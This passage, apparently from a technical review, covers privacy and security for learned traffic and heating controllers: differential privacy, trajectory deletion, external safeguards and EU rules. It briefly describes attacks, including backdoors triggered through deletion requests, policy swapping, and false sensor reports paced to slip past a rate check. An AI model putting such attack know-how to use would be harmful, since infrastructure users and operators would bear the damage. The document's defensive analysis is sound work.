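Qiao and Wang (2022), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Differential Privacy*, report that differential privacy causes almost no loss of performance with a medium-sized dataset. They study systems with few possible states and systems described by simple linear formulas. When there are few states, the algorithm can count how often each action led from one state to another and add noise to the counts.

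The amount of noise does not depend on how many people contribute. For trajectories of 24 hourly steps and an ε of about 2.2, the formula gives noise with a standard deviation of about 22. This changes a count of 10,000 by about 0.2%, but makes a count of 20 useless.

The method would not work for the Cologne signal. If its 16 inputs had just ten levels each, there would be $10^{16}$ possible observations. Nearly every count would be zero or one, so the noise would hide the real counts.

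Cong, Gan and colleagues (2026) extend the counting approach to continuous readings in *Privacy Preserving Reinforcement Learning with One-Sided Feedback*. They tested it on deciding how much stock to order, using simulated and real sales data. It performed nearly as well as a non-private method, although the gap grew with the number of readings and the length of the run. However, their theory assumes that the reward depends on the overall size of the readings and actions, not on which ones are large. This is false for a traffic signal, because ten cars waiting on an approach with a green light are less of a problem than ten waiting on one with a red light.

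An owner can also use differential privacy to create artificial records for others to train on. *PrivORL* (Gong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) first trains a diffusion model on public data from similar tasks, then fine-tunes it on the private data while adding noise. Anyone can train on the artificial records as often as they like without further loss of privacy.

They tested this with a ball that has to reach a goal in three simulated mazes. Controllers trained on real data scored an average of 78.6 (higher is better). Those trained on artificial trajectories scored 41.8 at ε = 10 and 30.2 at ε = 1. Protecting single steps instead of whole trajectories raised the scores to 69.3 and 51.9, but a household usually contributes far more than one step. The researchers ran a membership attack only on the single-step version, where it did little better than guessing.

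Protecting privacy therefore reduces performance only a little when the problem is simple or the dataset is huge. Nobody seems to have combined a strong privacy guarantee with good performance in neural-network controllers that have a realistic number of inputs.

### One household, 365 trajectories

A household in a year-long heating trial contributes 365 daily trajectories. Removing all of them takes 365 steps, and each step can change the probability of a given result by a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$. The total factor can therefore reach

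$$\left(e^{\varepsilon}\right)^{365} = e^{365\varepsilon},$$

so the household as a whole has a guarantee of only 365ε. For a household to get ε = 1, each day would need an ε of about 0.0027. The allowance δ also grows.

Theorists often avoid this problem by assuming that every trajectory comes from a different person, as *Towards Differentially Private Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (2026) does for online training.

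A better solution is to treat all of a household's records as one unit. PRIMORL could do this by training each copy of the networks on all the records from one household and limiting the total change to that copy. The procedure comes from federated learning, where it protects all the data on one participant's device.

But this leaves far fewer units to average over, since 30,000 daily trajectories are a year of data from only 82 households. To include about 30 households in each round, PRIMORL would have to select each one with a probability of 37% instead of 0.1%, which weakens the privacy guarantee much faster. Repeating the published tests with the same number of protected units would take a year of data from 30,000 households, or 11 million daily trajectories.

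*Preserving Expert-Level Privacy in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Sharma, Vinod and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that protects all the data from any one decision-maker, such as a doctor. The method looks for opening parts of trajectories that many of the decision-makers would probably have produced. It trains on these without noise, because they reveal little about any one person's choices, and adds noise when it trains on the rest.

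The tests used 3,000 simulated decision-makers on four tasks, including Cart-Pole and a simulation of HIV treatment. At ε = 10, the results were close to those without privacy protection. At lower values, such as ε = 5 or less on Cart-Pole, the method found too few shared stretches and had to add noise to everything.

The guarantee is weaker than it looks, because Sharma and colleagues set δ to 1 in 3,000. A system that published the complete records of one randomly chosen decision-maker would meet the same standard. The method would also be a poor choice for a heating trial, because it protects people's choices, such as thermostat settings, but not how the system responds. A home's temperature readings could therefore enter the part of the training that has no added noise.

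### Facts that every record shares

Differential privacy does not hide patterns shared across the dataset, even when it protects each household as a unit. It allows a policy to reveal anything it would have learned without a particular person's data. If a thousand recorded journeys all go around the same wall, removing one leaves 999 that show where the wall is.

In the maze tests, controllers trained with one algorithm scored 6.6 to 7.8 when the diffusion model had seen only public data from other mazes. After private training on single steps at ε = 10, they scored between 70 and 91. They had learned the layout of the maze and the position of the goal from the private data, which was the purpose of the training, so an attack that reconstructs a floor plan from a policy could still work on such a controller.

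Noise did not hide the reward function in Prakash and colleagues' experiments either. According to NIST's 2025 taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, differential privacy does not guarantee protection against model extraction, because it protects the data and not the model.

A controller trained for a single home is the extreme case. All its data are about one household, so strongly protecting that household would prevent the controller from learning anything about the home.

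### Deleting a trajectory after training

The GDPR often gives people the right to have their data erased. The surest way to remove a record's influence is to retrain the controller without it, which took more than three hours per controller in Gong and colleagues' tests on simulated robots. TrajDeleter, their alternative to retraining, took a little over three minutes.

TrajDeleter continues training the existing controller in two phases. The first looks for a policy $\pi$ that maximises

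$$\mathbb{E}_{s \in \text{kept}}\big[Q(s, \pi(s))\big] - \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{s \in \text{deleted}}\big[Q(s, \pi(s))\big],$$

where $\lambda$ sets how strongly to forget. The controller learns to choose worse actions in states from the deleted trajectories and good ones everywhere else. The second phase adjusts the value estimates for the remaining data back towards the original controller's, which makes the result more stable.

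Gong and colleagues used TrajAuditor to check whether the deletion had worked. Depending on the robot, TrajAuditor no longer detected 90.5% to 99.5% of the deleted trajectories, and the average reward stayed within about 2% of a retrained controller's. Deletion worked badly for one of the six training algorithms, where TrajAuditor still detected 41% to 61% of the deleted trajectories on two robots. Gong and colleagues suggest that the check was inaccurate for this algorithm, but its known weakness there was failing to detect trajectories that were still in use, which would make deletion look more successful.

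Passing the check is also weaker evidence than it seems, because TrajAuditor looks for value estimates that differ from the original controller's, and TrajDeleter changes those same estimates. A better test is whether the resulting controller matches one retrained without the deleted trajectories, and it did not always match. With one algorithm on Hopper, TrajAuditor wrongly flagged 7% to 10% of the deleted trajectories after retraining, but none after TrajDeleter. Such an overcorrection might help an attacker work out which records were deleted. Teaching a controller to act badly in certain states also seems unwise if it could meet similar states again.

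Retraining is better for a network as small as the Cologne one. Gong and colleagues acknowledge that approximate deletion may not meet legal requirements. A malicious contributor could also use a deletion request to activate a hidden backdoor, as Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) describe in *UBA-ORL*. Owners should therefore retest a controller after every deletion.

### Protections outside the policy

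Several older security measures work regardless of how the controller was trained.

| Measure | What it can stop | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping less data | Theft of detailed logs | Whatever the policy has already learned |
| Signing sensor reports | Forged messages and, with strict certificates, one car posing as ten | False reports from a device with valid credentials |
| Cross-checking sensor reports | Readings that contradict another sensor or the laws of physics | Small or gradual changes, and attackers who control both sources |
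| Restricting access to weights | Direct copying, white-box attacks and replacement of the policy | Imitation by watching, and backdoors planted during training |
| An independent safety layer | Conflicting green lights and lasting overloads | Delays, wasted energy and deliberate shutdowns |
| A tested fallback | Long disruption after someone notices the attack | Unnoticed attacks, and attackers who trigger the fallback on purpose |

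Keeping less data is probably the most effective privacy measure, because stealing logs is the easiest way to learn about people. The owner can also store less precise data. Some positions in the Volkswagen leak were rounded to about 10 km, which is too coarse to identify a driveway. But an owner who deletes the archive can no longer leave out one person's records and retrain the controller. TrajDeleter also needs the remaining records, and an archive helps to prove that somebody else has trained on the data.

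Cross-checks can catch some of the false reports that signatures let through, although a simple check may only slow an attacker down. If a traffic signal rejects any report that a queue has grown by more than five cars in ten seconds, an attacker who adds five false cars every ten seconds can still reach 20 within 40 seconds. Comparing the reports with data from a separate camera is a stronger check, because the attacker then has to deceive the camera too.

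Restricting access to the weights protects privacy and trade secrets more than traffic flow, since knowing the weights hardly helped the attacker in Cologne. The owner should also sign the weight file and have the controller reject any file without a valid signature. This stops an intruder from swapping in a backdoored policy, but it doesn't help if the policy already had a backdoor when the owner signed it.

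A safety layer has to be out of the attacker's reach, unlike the protection relays that intruders disabled at two of the Polish sites. It should also use its own measurements, since a false reading could otherwise mislead both the layer and the controller.

Simple limits on devices can reduce the harm from a coordinated attack. British rules for home car chargers, for example, require a random delay of up to ten minutes by default before a change in charging. If 10,000 home batteries had the same delay, the 100 MW jump in demand from the earlier example would become a rise of about 10 MW per minute. This would give grid operators more time to respond, as long as the attacker could not switch off the delay.

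Staff need to practise using a fallback. Backups kept the outage short at the smaller Polish heating plant. The owner of a traffic signal should also measure how well the fallback performs, because switching to a poor timetable can cause longer waits than the attack, as it usually did in Cologne.

Adversarial training and tools that repair suspect readings, such as MDRC, can add protection. They are less dependable than a conflict monitor or relay because they may fail against kinds of false readings their designers did not expect.

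### What laws and official guidance require

The EU's AI Act has the most specific rules. It classes AI as high-risk if it is a safety component in managing road traffic or supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. Providers must make high-risk systems resilient to attack, including, where appropriate, measures against poisoned data, tampered models, inputs designed to cause mistakes and breaches of confidentiality. The systems must also allow human oversight and keep automatic logs. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027.

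It is unclear how many learned controllers the rules will cover. The Act's introductory text describes safety components as systems that directly protect infrastructure or people, but that the infrastructure does not need to function. A controller that only shortens queues may not fit that description if a separate monitor prevents conflicting green lights. A better independent safety layer may therefore make it easier to argue that the controller is not a safety component.

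The Act also makes it harder to follow the advice to keep less data, because organizations that use high-risk systems must generally keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months. They can limit the privacy risk by logging the controller's decisions and faults without vehicle identifiers or other unnecessary personal details.

NIS2, the EU's main cybersecurity directive, already applies through national laws. It covers many medium-sized and large energy companies, as well as road authorities that control traffic. It excludes public bodies if managing traffic is not an essential part of their work, so it may not cover some cities. Covered organizations must manage risks from suppliers, control access, keep backups and plan for incidents. After becoming aware of a significant incident, they must give an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and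 a final report within a month of that notification.

These duties suit attacks like the one in Poland, where equipment visibly stopped. They may help less when a controller makes drivers wait longer, because the operator might not notice the incident or might not consider it significant.

CISA and its partner agencies advise operators who use AI in industrial equipment to keep people responsible for decisions and to make sure that an AI system can fail without disrupting critical operations. Their guidance is voluntary, as is NIST's taxonomy, which is mainly useful as a checklist of attacks to test for. Neither these documents nor the two EU laws set a maximum ε for training data or a maximum loss of performance under attack, so owners have to choose and justify these limits themselves.
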